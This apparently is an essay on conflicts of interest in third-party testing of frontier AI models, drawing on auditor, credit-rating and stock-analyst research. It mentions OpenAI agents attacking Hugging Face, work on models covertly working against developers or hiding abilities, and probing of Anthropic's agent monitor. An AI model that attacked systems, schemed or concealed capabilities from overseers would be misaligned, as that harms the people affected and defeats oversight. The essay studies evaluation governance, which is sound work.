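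AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, identifies a flaw in these plans. Developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives those organisations a financial reason to be lenient. Competition then rewards leniency, the opposite of what its supporters want, because the customer is the company under test. The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that an insurer risks its own money on its assessment of a developer.

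Fathom, which supports licensing, compares three proposals in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* and calls OpenAI's the weakest at separating developers from testers, because developers would hire their own auditors instead of using government-licensed evaluators with rules on conflicts of interest. But a licence only limits whom a developer may choose. Gujarat's auditors were licensed, and the regulator could have revoked their licences. The head of the regulator told the researchers that the board knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

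Credit rating agencies had government approval too. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl recalls how banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. If an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to give the ratings banks wanted would have lost its share of a booming market.

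### When a good name is worth more than the next job

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that evaluators depend on their credibility. A report from a notoriously lenient evaluator is of little use to a developer that wants people to believe it. An evaluator that flatters one developer also risks losing its donors, staff and other clients. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that independent verification will become a trusted signal, as financial audits did.

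Evidence from Gujarat itself gives the reply some support. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen themselves. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the colleges found, but the firms varied widely, and the best showed no bias. Compared with a fairly inaccurate firm (25th percentile), a fairly accurate one (75th percentile) was associated with a fee about 12% higher and 22% fewer costly penalties for the plant.

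The researchers' explanation is that clean plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide, while dirtier plants settled for poor audits. Reputation therefore kept some auditors honest, but mainly those whose customers wanted honesty. A developer has a similar reason to choose a strict evaluator if it is confident in its model, but not if the model is worrying.

OpenAI's recent behaviour fits the reply better. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it turned to METR and Apollo Research, which its critics respect. A developer under that much suspicion needs a tester people believe. A legal duty to obtain an audit could weaken this effect, because it creates customers, like Gujarat's polluting plants, that need a report on file but don't need to persuade anyone.

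#### How soon the truth comes out

Reputation also keeps an evaluator honest only if mistakes come to light. In the earlier example, the evaluator lost 14 by writing a harsh report. Suppose its reputation is worth 200 and a softened report has a 10% chance of being exposed. If exposure would come within a year, the expected loss from softening the report is 18, so the evaluator does better to be honest. If exposure would take ten years, the expected loss in today's terms is only about 7, and the evaluator does better to please the developer.

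Scholl argues that the rating agencies faced a delay of about this length, and that the eventual penalties were too small to threaten their survival. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. Arthur Andersen did lose its clients after Enron, but the fear of losing one of the best reputations in accounting hadn't made it stand up to Enron in time. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. A regulator with only a few dozen AI evaluators to rely on would have the same reason to be lenient.

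In AI testing, how quickly outsiders can catch a lenient finding depends on what it covers. If an evaluator understates how well a model writes code, outsiders will notice within weeks of the release, because anyone can try it. But they can't check a claim about the developer's internal systems, or about a version of the model without its safeguards. Embedded evaluators will work on much of this hidden material, so their readers will have the least chance of catching a lenient judgement.

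Even when a model obviously fails after release, its evaluator may not suffer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about situations outside the test. The evaluator can therefore say, often truthfully, that the test didn't cover the situation in which the model misbehaved. Readers may never learn whether the evaluator was careless, lenient or unlucky.

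#### Evaluators with one main client

A good reputation is worth more to an evaluator with many clients. If the evaluator in the example worked for only one developer, its reputation would be worth roughly the 43 it hoped to earn from that developer. A 10% chance of exposure within a year would then mean an expected loss of about 4, far less than the 14 it would lose by reporting harshly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) similarly warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that small assessors can come to rely on regular contracts from a single AI company.

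The established AI evaluators are better placed, since the same few organisations work with several developers. A developer would also struggle to replace them, which gives them some bargaining power. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but add that without government oversight, reporting hasn't stayed reliable even in very concentrated markets in the United States.

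Much of this protection depends on whose opinion evaluators care about. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small, with heavy overlap between developers' staff and the people developers contract. If evaluators mostly care what this circle thinks of them, they may be more afraid of seeming unreasonable to developers than of seeming soft to the public.

### What records could reveal

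To find out whether developers punish harsh reports, a regulator could require developers and evaluators to keep the following records:

- every evaluator that the developer approached, hired or turned down for each model, with dates
- the developer's reasons for not renewing an engagement, written at the time, and the evaluator's own account
- the draft findings as well as the final ones, with the dates on which the developer saw them
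- changes in the scope, budget or notice that an evaluator received from one model to the next
- the share of each evaluator's income that comes from each developer

American financial regulation has a precedent for the second item. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change and disclose any disagreements over accounting from the previous two years. The departing auditor must then say in writing whether it agrees with the company's account. A company can still replace a strict auditor, but investors can ask about the dispute while it is recent.

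A regulator might use these records to catch a crude case, such as a developer that cancelled a contract the day after it read a damaging draft, but would be much less likely to detect a pattern. If a developer dropped 40% of evaluators after a harsh report and 10% after a mild one, the regulator would need about 32 reports of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even this large difference by the usual statistical standard. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted about 166 outside evaluations across all developers, and many came from the same few organisations, so the number of separate decisions to keep or drop an evaluator must be far smaller.

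The Gujarat researchers had this difficulty even with better data than an AI regulator is likely to have. They knew the fees at 113 plants and had independent measurements of each auditor's accuracy. But with only 17 auditors to compare, they couldn't rule out that the 12% difference in fees was due to chance.

If the threat of losing the next engagement worked perfectly, more data on which evaluators developers keep wouldn't reveal it. Evaluators who expect to be dropped for harsh reports will write fewer of them, so developers will have fewer evaluators to drop. If every evaluator kept its place, that could mean developers tolerate criticism or that evaluators were afraid to offer any. Departures are also hard to interpret, because an evaluator may leave by choice after a quarrel over access.

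A regulator can avoid some of these problems by checking the reports themselves. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review a random sample of evaluations, the most important ones, and any that attract credible complaints. Evaluators would have to redo unsupported work at their own expense, and they could lose their official status for serious or repeated failures. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that includes AI companies, wants professional bodies to publish disciplinary outcomes, which would expose bad work sooner and make a good reputation more valuable.

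The reviewers would need the evaluator's transcripts and, for some findings, the same version of the model. They would have to prove only that the evidence didn't support the report, not why the report was too mild. The developer could still pass over a strict evaluator next time, and a regulator can't ban that without taking away the developer's choice of evaluator. The regulator could make the threat of losing work less immediate by requiring contracts that cover several models and that the developer can't end early without giving the regulator its reasons. A longer contract would also let the evaluator learn the developer's systems, though the evaluator would still have to think about renewal as the contract ran out.

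## Is early access to models a reward or a tool of the work?

Evaluators need early access to test an unreleased model, and only the developer can provide it. A regulator therefore can't ban access without ending the test. But access also brings an evaluator data, standing and donations, so the developer could still use it as a reward even if the regulator banned fees and chose the evaluators itself.

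### Why testers can't do without it

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine everything and retrain the model on new examples.

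Shallow access makes testers more likely to miss a dangerous capability that a model has (a false negative). An evaluator who asks a public model how to grow a pathogen may get a refusal, which reveals little about what the model could do with its safeguards switched off. Short access has the same effect. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

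METR's evaluations depend heavily on developers' cooperation. Its list of them has 15 entries between March 2023 and September 2026, and METR marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download.

Some questions require access to the company as well as the model. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. METR and Redwood Research had a harder time at OpenAI that summer, when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

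### What else the evaluator gains

In a progress report, METR (2025) cited its review of an Anthropic risk report and its pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as recent achievements. This is reasonable, since donors want to know whether an evaluator can examine the models that matter. But it means that a developer who withdraws access also weakens the evaluator's case for its next grant.

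A regulator should worry about the developer's discretion over access, not access itself. Suppose a period inside a developer is worth 40 to an evaluator. If the evaluator will be invited back whatever it writes, it has no reason to be lenient to get that 40. If a harsh report cuts the chance of another invitation from 90% to 60%, as in the earlier example, the reward for mildness is 30% of 40, or 12, and it comes entirely from the developer's freedom to decide whom to invite back.

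A developer can use that freedom when it admits an evaluator and when the evaluator wants to see more, publish or come back. The agreements of autumn 2026 vary widely in how much they restrict that freedom.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had admitted six METR employees. Clubic reports that they have a desk, company equipment, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers, the design of the models, and a few other defined categories. Anthropic says it will generally try to share design details too if the question is important enough.

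METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can only require METR to redact passages that fall into narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted. The METR team on this project also works separately from the rest of METR, so that colleagues on other projects with Anthropic don't see the team's material.

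These terms take away much of Anthropic's discretion during the work and at publication, but the company still decides who gets access. Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to continue the arrangement. It compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. Most importantly, a bank can't choose its examiners.

Anthropic has set up three levels for other evaluators. At the lowest, an evaluator does a targeted investigation with whatever access Anthropic gives it, and publishes only with Anthropic's consent. At the middle level, it sees more and publishes freely, subject to redactions. The top level, which only METR has reached, adds near-employee access.

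SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may consider giving it wider access and publishing rights once it has finished. This is a sensible way to begin because Anthropic needs to learn whether a new partner can keep secrets and do the work. But SecureBio will write its review knowing that Anthropic will read it before deciding whether to move SecureBio up a level.

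### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme a month later, on 16 November. The table compares its terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | A few excluded categories | Redactions in narrow categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run, within agreed access and resources | Redaction of confidential information |
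| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff it may talk to, and can withhold information on technical, security or commercial grounds | Redactions, and a special rule for what staff say |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the team and decides each request for more access | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
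| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a published definition | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for the assessment. If OpenAI turns down a request for more access, Transluce will publish the refusal and explain how it affected the conclusions. It will also give its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

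Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much to show it next time. The committee offers some protection because it will see Transluce's findings and is separate from the safety team's management, but it is still part of OpenAI.

#### The gap between the pledge and the terms

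In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

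Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The critics are therefore right that the terms fall short of the pledge.

OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A narrow first attempt is defensible, especially when the evaluators will see trade secrets.

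Narrow access also leaves the developer with more to offer later. An evaluator that has all the access it needs could lose it by writing a harsh report, but one still waiting for access to Slack, more staff and a second training run can also hope to gain it by writing a mild one. OpenAI may widen access for entirely good reasons, but each assessor will know that OpenAI decides when to do so.

OpenAI has also dismissed three safety employees, who later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The dismissals are disputed and don't establish that OpenAI punishes staff for helping evaluators, but they could make other employees more cautious about talking to an assessor.

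### Who decides what the public reads

A developer that controls publication can weaken an adverse finding without rewarding anyone. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, though both had endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence in September. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed, and the METR agreement followed a week later.

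Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

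That is less control than OpenAI had in June over METR's post about its GPT-5.6 Sol model. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval because METR had received sensitive information. Readers can make allowances for this, but they can't tell whether OpenAI's review changed the post.

Developers have real secrets to protect. Evaluators who work for several companies could carry a training method from one to another, even by accident. Developers may also need to close security holes before anyone describes them in public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be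 the evidence a reader needs to judge the risk.

Letting a developer redact secrets from an evaluator's report does less damage than letting it approve the text. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model's safeguards are "inadequate" and describes a confidential monitoring system as evidence. A developer that can only redact secrets can remove the description but not the word "inadequate". If the developer must approve the text, it can suggest "could be improved" instead, and the evaluator may accept the change to get the rest of the report published that month.

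Apollo's agreement has a more unusual restriction, which Mowshowitz quotes. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a fortnight, for example, Apollo couldn't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. The same applies to anything else Apollo learns from employees. This protects OpenAI from rumour and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that might count against it. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

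*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential, and calls it "meta-transparency". OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Outsiders will struggle to check whether OpenAI follows this rule, since a passage can be both confidential and embarrassing.

### Has access softened any findings?

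The most direct evidence that access affects reports comes from METR and Redwood. Their investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's goodwill from the start. OpenAI first planned two days on site, and the researchers eventually had six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters. They also said that when making judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

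This is good evidence that the hope of future access influenced how two respected evaluators wrote. It is not evidence of a side contract, because OpenAI needn't have asked for anything, and the evaluators were partly hoping to protect other people's access. An evaluator who cares about AI risk has a respectable reason to want developers to keep granting access. That makes the influence harder to resist, because softening a sentence can seem worthwhile if it allows a better investigation next time.

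#### METR's review of May 2026

The evidence on the other side includes reports that plainly criticised a developer. In May 2026, METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued in that report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

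Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could take over that research completely. METR wrote that, with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

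METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic therefore had to accept criticism of its reasoning but no finding that the model was dangerous, and the model was already on sale. Much less was probably at stake than with a harsh verdict before release.

Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has given anyone. This is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't punish criticism, or at least not criticism of this kind from an evaluator it would struggle to replace. A little-known evaluator couldn't safely assume that Anthropic would treat it the same way.

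#### METR's assessment of November 2026

From 12 August to 29 October, in a project separate from the embedded team, METR also examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw results for unreleased models and interviewed staff. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure might be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

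The report was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so an evaluator anxious to please it would have had good reason to leave that conclusion out.

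Other readers may have taken the main finding as good news for Anthropic, since investors usually like to hear that a company's products are improving quickly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The criticism of the August report is therefore better evidence of METR's independence than the estimate is.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted the point in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would also increase the danger by showing other developers how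 to go faster.

His second argument is strong, but it has a consequence for side contracts. METR could have done Anthropic a favour by publishing an estimate of 1.6 instead of 2. That was well within its stated range, and no outsider could have checked the hidden evidence. Nothing suggests that METR did this, but heavy redaction makes hard evidence more like soft information, at least for the public.

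Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, with all four companies taking part. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Such statements at least let readers tell a lightly redacted report from a heavily redacted one.

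#### Reports that nobody wrote

These cases show that an evaluator with deep access can criticise its host, but not how often access prevents criticism, because an evaluator that holds back leaves little evidence of it. Suppose ten evaluators find serious problems. Four publish them, three choose gentler words, and three decide to study something less contentious. The public would see four tough reports and might conclude that access had done no harm.

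The visible cases also come from METR, whose reputation developers want to benefit from. Smaller groups may be less willing to risk a dispute with a developer. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up for their privileged access.

To measure the effect, a researcher would need many evaluators, a record of what each one said, and an independent way to check whether it was true. AI testing has none of these yet, but all three have been available in the stock market for decades.

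### What happened to stock analysts

Analysts at banks and brokers forecast companies' profits and recommend whether to buy or sell their shares. Before 2000, American managers could legally tell a favoured analyst things that other investors didn't know, for instance in a private call. Analysts depended on these conversations much as evaluators depend on developers, and researchers can compare each forecast with the profit the company later announced.

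Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, showed that an analyst who cares only about accuracy may still make her forecasts too optimistic to please managers. A forecast's average squared error is its bias squared plus its variance (how widely the errors scatter). In an invented example, an honest analyst without access to managers has no bias and a variance of 100, so her average squared error is 100. If she raises her forecasts by 4 and managers give her information in return that cuts the variance to 36, her error falls to 16 plus 36, or 52. Lim found that real forecasts varied across analysts and companies as this theory predicts.

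The same reasoning could tempt an honest AI evaluator, since a little leniency might get them much better access to the model. Investors can learn that an analyst is usually 4 too high and subtract 4, but readers of AI evaluations see too few cases to do this. The results also often concern a threshold, such as whether a model can help build a weapon, where a small bias can reverse the answer.

#### Do friendly analysts learn more?

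*The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival* (Ke and Yu, 2006) looked at analysts who forecast high profits early and then lowered their figures just before the results. Managers like this pattern because it keeps the share price up and then lets the company beat expectations. These analysts made more accurate forecasts than others and were less likely to lose their jobs. The pattern was stronger where profits were hard to predict, which is where inside information helps most. It held whether or not the analyst's employer also did investment banking, so the hope of winning banking business can't be the whole explanation.

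Other results are less clear. Das, Levine and Sivaramakrishnan (1998), in *Earnings Predictability and Bias in Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, found that analysts were more optimistic about companies whose profits were hard to predict, and interpreted this as an attempt to gain access. Eames and Glover (2003), in *Earnings Predictability and the Direction of Analysts' Earnings Forecast Errors*, found that this relationship disappeared once they accounted for the level of the companies' profits. A forecast can look flattering just because a company did unexpectedly badly.

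An experiment avoids that problem. In *Relationship Incentives and the Optimistic/Pessimistic Pattern in Analysts' Forecasts* (2008), Libby, Hunton, Tan and Seybert gave 81 experienced analysts a company's past results and its managers' guidance, and asked them to forecast its profit. They asked some analysts to imagine a good relationship with the managers, while others had no particular tie. Both groups were more optimistic early in the quarter than late, but the difference was significantly larger among those with the good relationship. When the researchers asked afterwards, many analysts knew about the pattern and said access to information was part of the reason for it. The forecasts were hypothetical, so the experiment is better evidence of the motive than of the size of the effect in real markets.

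Analysts also have a reason to be frank. Brown, Call, Clement and Sharp (2015) surveyed 365 of them for *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*. The analysts rated private communication with managers as more useful than their own primary research, but also said a forecast well below everyone else's often raised their credibility with investors. AI evaluators may similarly gain credibility with sceptical readers by reporting bad news.

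#### The rule against selective disclosure

In August 2000, the SEC adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD, which took effect that October. A company that deliberately gives important non-public information to analysts or certain investors must make it public at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must make the information public promptly. One of the SEC's reasons for the rule was that analysts might slant their work to keep their access.

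As with the ban on consulting by auditors, the SEC didn't have to prove a motive. Managers could still talk to analysts, and the rule only reduced what they could offer a favourite.

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, tested whether this worked. Before the rule, analysts who issued more favourable recommendations then improved their forecast accuracy more than analysts who issued less favourable ones, which is consistent with managers rewarding them with information. After the rule, this advantage no longer appeared.

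Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell-Side School Ties*, studied analysts who had attended the same university as a senior manager or director of a company they covered. Before the American disclosure rule, shares these analysts recommended buying earned about 9.4% a year more than those recommended by analysts without such ties. Afterwards, the difference was close to zero. It persisted in Britain, where disclosure rules hadn't changed, so the American fall is less likely to have been due only to the end of the dot-com boom. The study shows that analysts had gained valuable information through their connections, but it doesn't show that they had flattered anyone to get it.

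*The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2004) found that share prices moved 28% less in response to analysts' forecasts and recommendations after the rule took effect, probably because analysts had less private information to pass on. But public announcements didn't fully replace the private conversations. *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (Gomes, Gorton and Madureira, 2007) concluded that small companies found it more expensive to raise money, especially if their business was complicated to explain.

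Managers could also still reward analysts in other ways. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts During Earnings Conference Calls*, studied the public calls on which managers answer questions about their results. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to be allowed to ask a question, and analysts who downgraded the shares became less likely to be. Both effects were weaker for prestigious analysts. If AI developers behave the same way, METR's experience will be a poor guide to how they treat lesser-known evaluators.

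Copying Regulation FD wouldn't work for AI testing. The rule exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, as evaluators with access to unreleased models do, so it wouldn't cover them. Without that exemption, a developer would have to publish a model to have it tested, which could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. The rule's removal of favouritism is still worth copying. A developer could offer every qualified evaluator the same access on the same published terms. A legal right to that access would go further, because the developer would no longer decide whether to grant it.

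## What does the prospect of a job at the developer do to a tester?

A developer required to give every qualified evaluator the same access could still offer a tester a job. The job would benefit the tester personally, so a rule on her organisation's fees and contracts wouldn't cover it. A few years at a developer could also be worth far more to her than computing credits are to her employer.

Some testers used to work at the developer they now test, some are discussing a job there, and many more haven't discussed one but would like one someday. The four questions have different answers for each group, though critics tend to call all three cases the "revolving door".

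| | Past job | Live offer or job talks | Unspoken hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a regulator see it? | Usually, from a CV | Only if the tester or the developer declares it | No |
| Can anyone prove that it depends on the findings? | No, since the job came before the findings | Rarely, without a message or a witness | No, since nobody has offered anything |
| Can the test do without it? | Yes, but at a cost in expertise | Yes, if a colleague takes over | No, since any skilled tester might want the job |
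| Does the deal hold without a court? | There is no deal | Partly, since the developer can wait for the report before it signs | Yes, if testers can see whom developers hire |

### Testers who used to work at a developer

Many evaluators used to work at a developer. METR's profile of its founder, *Beth Barnes*, lists work at OpenAI on safety targets and on checking code models for misalignment before release. METR's staff also include former employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Government institutes recruit from the same group of people. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, ran the research centre from which METR grew, and later led AI safety at the US institute that became CAISI.

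A past job at the developer can leave a tester with ties to it, although the job can't have been a reward for a report she hadn't yet written. She may still own shares, have friends on the team she is testing, or have signed an agreement not to criticise the developer. Before 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to sign such agreements, and it released most of them from these agreements only after the practice became public. A regulator can ask to see any such agreement, so this is one of the easier ties to check.

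A tester may also end up judging her own earlier work. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that tested GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI and other developers. Bak-Coleman found no mention of Cunningham's old job in the report's independence checklist.

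Neither case is evidence of leniency. People who know how a company works may be better at finding its problems, and not everyone who leaves is fond of it. A rule that barred all former employees would exclude many of the most capable testers. A regulator would do better to publish their employment history and stop them from judging systems they helped build.

### A tester in talks with the company

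One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who cites METR's disclosures. METR recorded "No" for the AEF-1 question on whether any evaluator was simultaneously working for the company. That was accurate, since the evaluator didn't work there yet, but the question didn't cover the job talks, which mattered more.

The talks took place when Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public, in what KSL reported could be the largest such offering ever. A job offer from a company about to go public usually includes shares. If the offer promises a fixed number of shares, the tester loses money when the company's value falls. If it promises shares worth a fixed amount on the day she starts, a fall before that day would get her more shares. A regulator would therefore need to see the terms of an offer to know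 whether it might make her want the company's value to rise or fall before she starts.

There is no evidence that the talks affected the assessment. Other people worked on it too, and it found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. Bak-Coleman doesn't say what the evaluator worked on, when the talks began or how they ended. These details matter because someone who checked the interview notes would have had much less influence than someone who helped choose the headline estimate.

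METR has a sensible test for such cases, quoted by Bak-Coleman. Staff should write down the full details of the conflict and what the person contributed, then ask whether publishing this would make "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" trust the assessment materially less. Many readers would probably trust it a little less if the person had helped to write the conclusions. In that case, a colleague can easily take over, and someone else can check the work already done. US law already requires federal officials to step back from matters affecting an organisation they are negotiating with for a job.

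Making people declare job talks is harder. American stock analysts had to disclose in their research reports if they were seeking a job at a company they covered. A study reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* examined hundreds of relevant reports by analysts who made such moves and found no disclosures. METR's openness is therefore to its credit. A regulator that wanted the same openness from every tester could require the developer to report job talks too, so that a tester could hide them only if the developer also kept quiet.

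Even then, the developer could postpone any job talks until the report was out. A rule on live offers would therefore leave some testers hoping for an offer instead of having one.

### Hopes that nobody mentions

Testers embedded at a developer have more opportunity to start hoping for a job there. The six METR employees inside Anthropic make up about a sixth of METR's staff. Anthropic's managers can see how they reason, how quickly they work and how they handle disagreement, which is more than most employers learn about a candidate before hiring.

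A tester in this position has nothing to declare, since she may never have asked about a job and may not want one. The developer doesn't need to promise anything either if it has a record of hiring friendly testers, because other testers can see where their former colleagues went. If it has a record of hiring critics instead, testers would conclude that criticism improves their chances of a job.

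### Pay, and the shortage of people

METR has said that it competes directly with developers for talent, so it advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Its job postings have offered up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, but it still struggled to hire enough researchers. Barnes said the problem was talent rather than money. METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. That would cover four years at the top advertised salary for each of the roughly 35 staff it had at the time.

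However, a developer can offer shares as well as a base salary, which a nonprofit cannot do. In an invented example, an evaluator pays a researcher $400,000 a year and a developer would pay her $700,000, including shares. Over four years the difference is $1.2 million. If a mild report raised her chance of getting the job from 10% to 15%, it would be worth an expected $60,000 to her, although nobody had offered her anything.

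A developer that rewards a tester with a job gives up nothing if it needs her skills and she is the best candidate. If she is a poor candidate, it has to employ a poor researcher for years in return for one report. The easiest testers to reward with a job are therefore the ones the developer would have wanted anyway, which is why an outsider can learn so little from the hire.

The shortage of talent also gives testers some protection. A good researcher who offends Anthropic can apply to OpenAI or Google, so she may have less to fear from a harsh report than the head of a small evaluator whose next engagement depends on one developer. But the same shortage lets a developer weaken outside testing without corrupting anyone. If it hires the two people at an evaluator who best understand how models hide their abilities, there may be nobody outside the developer who can repeat their old tests,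 though the two may do excellent work in their new jobs.

### Would a future job make testers lenient or strict?

Economists have two opposed theories of what a monitor does when she might later work for the monitored firm.

In the leniency theory, a monitor goes easy on a firm because she expects it to hire people it likes. The congressman Barney Frank, who helped write American financial law after the 2008 crisis, thought it would go against human nature to criticise a company and then hope for a job there. In some versions, the firm may also hire a monitor for her influence over former colleagues, which gives her a reason to cultivate contacts instead of doing her work.

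In the skill theory, firms hire monitors because they are good at something, and a monitor who wants a job has to show that she is good at it. Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, attributes this idea to Che (1995), and lists Salant (1995) on the same side. Her own model describes analysts at a credit rating agency who might move to an investment bank. An analyst's measured accuracy is

y = αe + ε,

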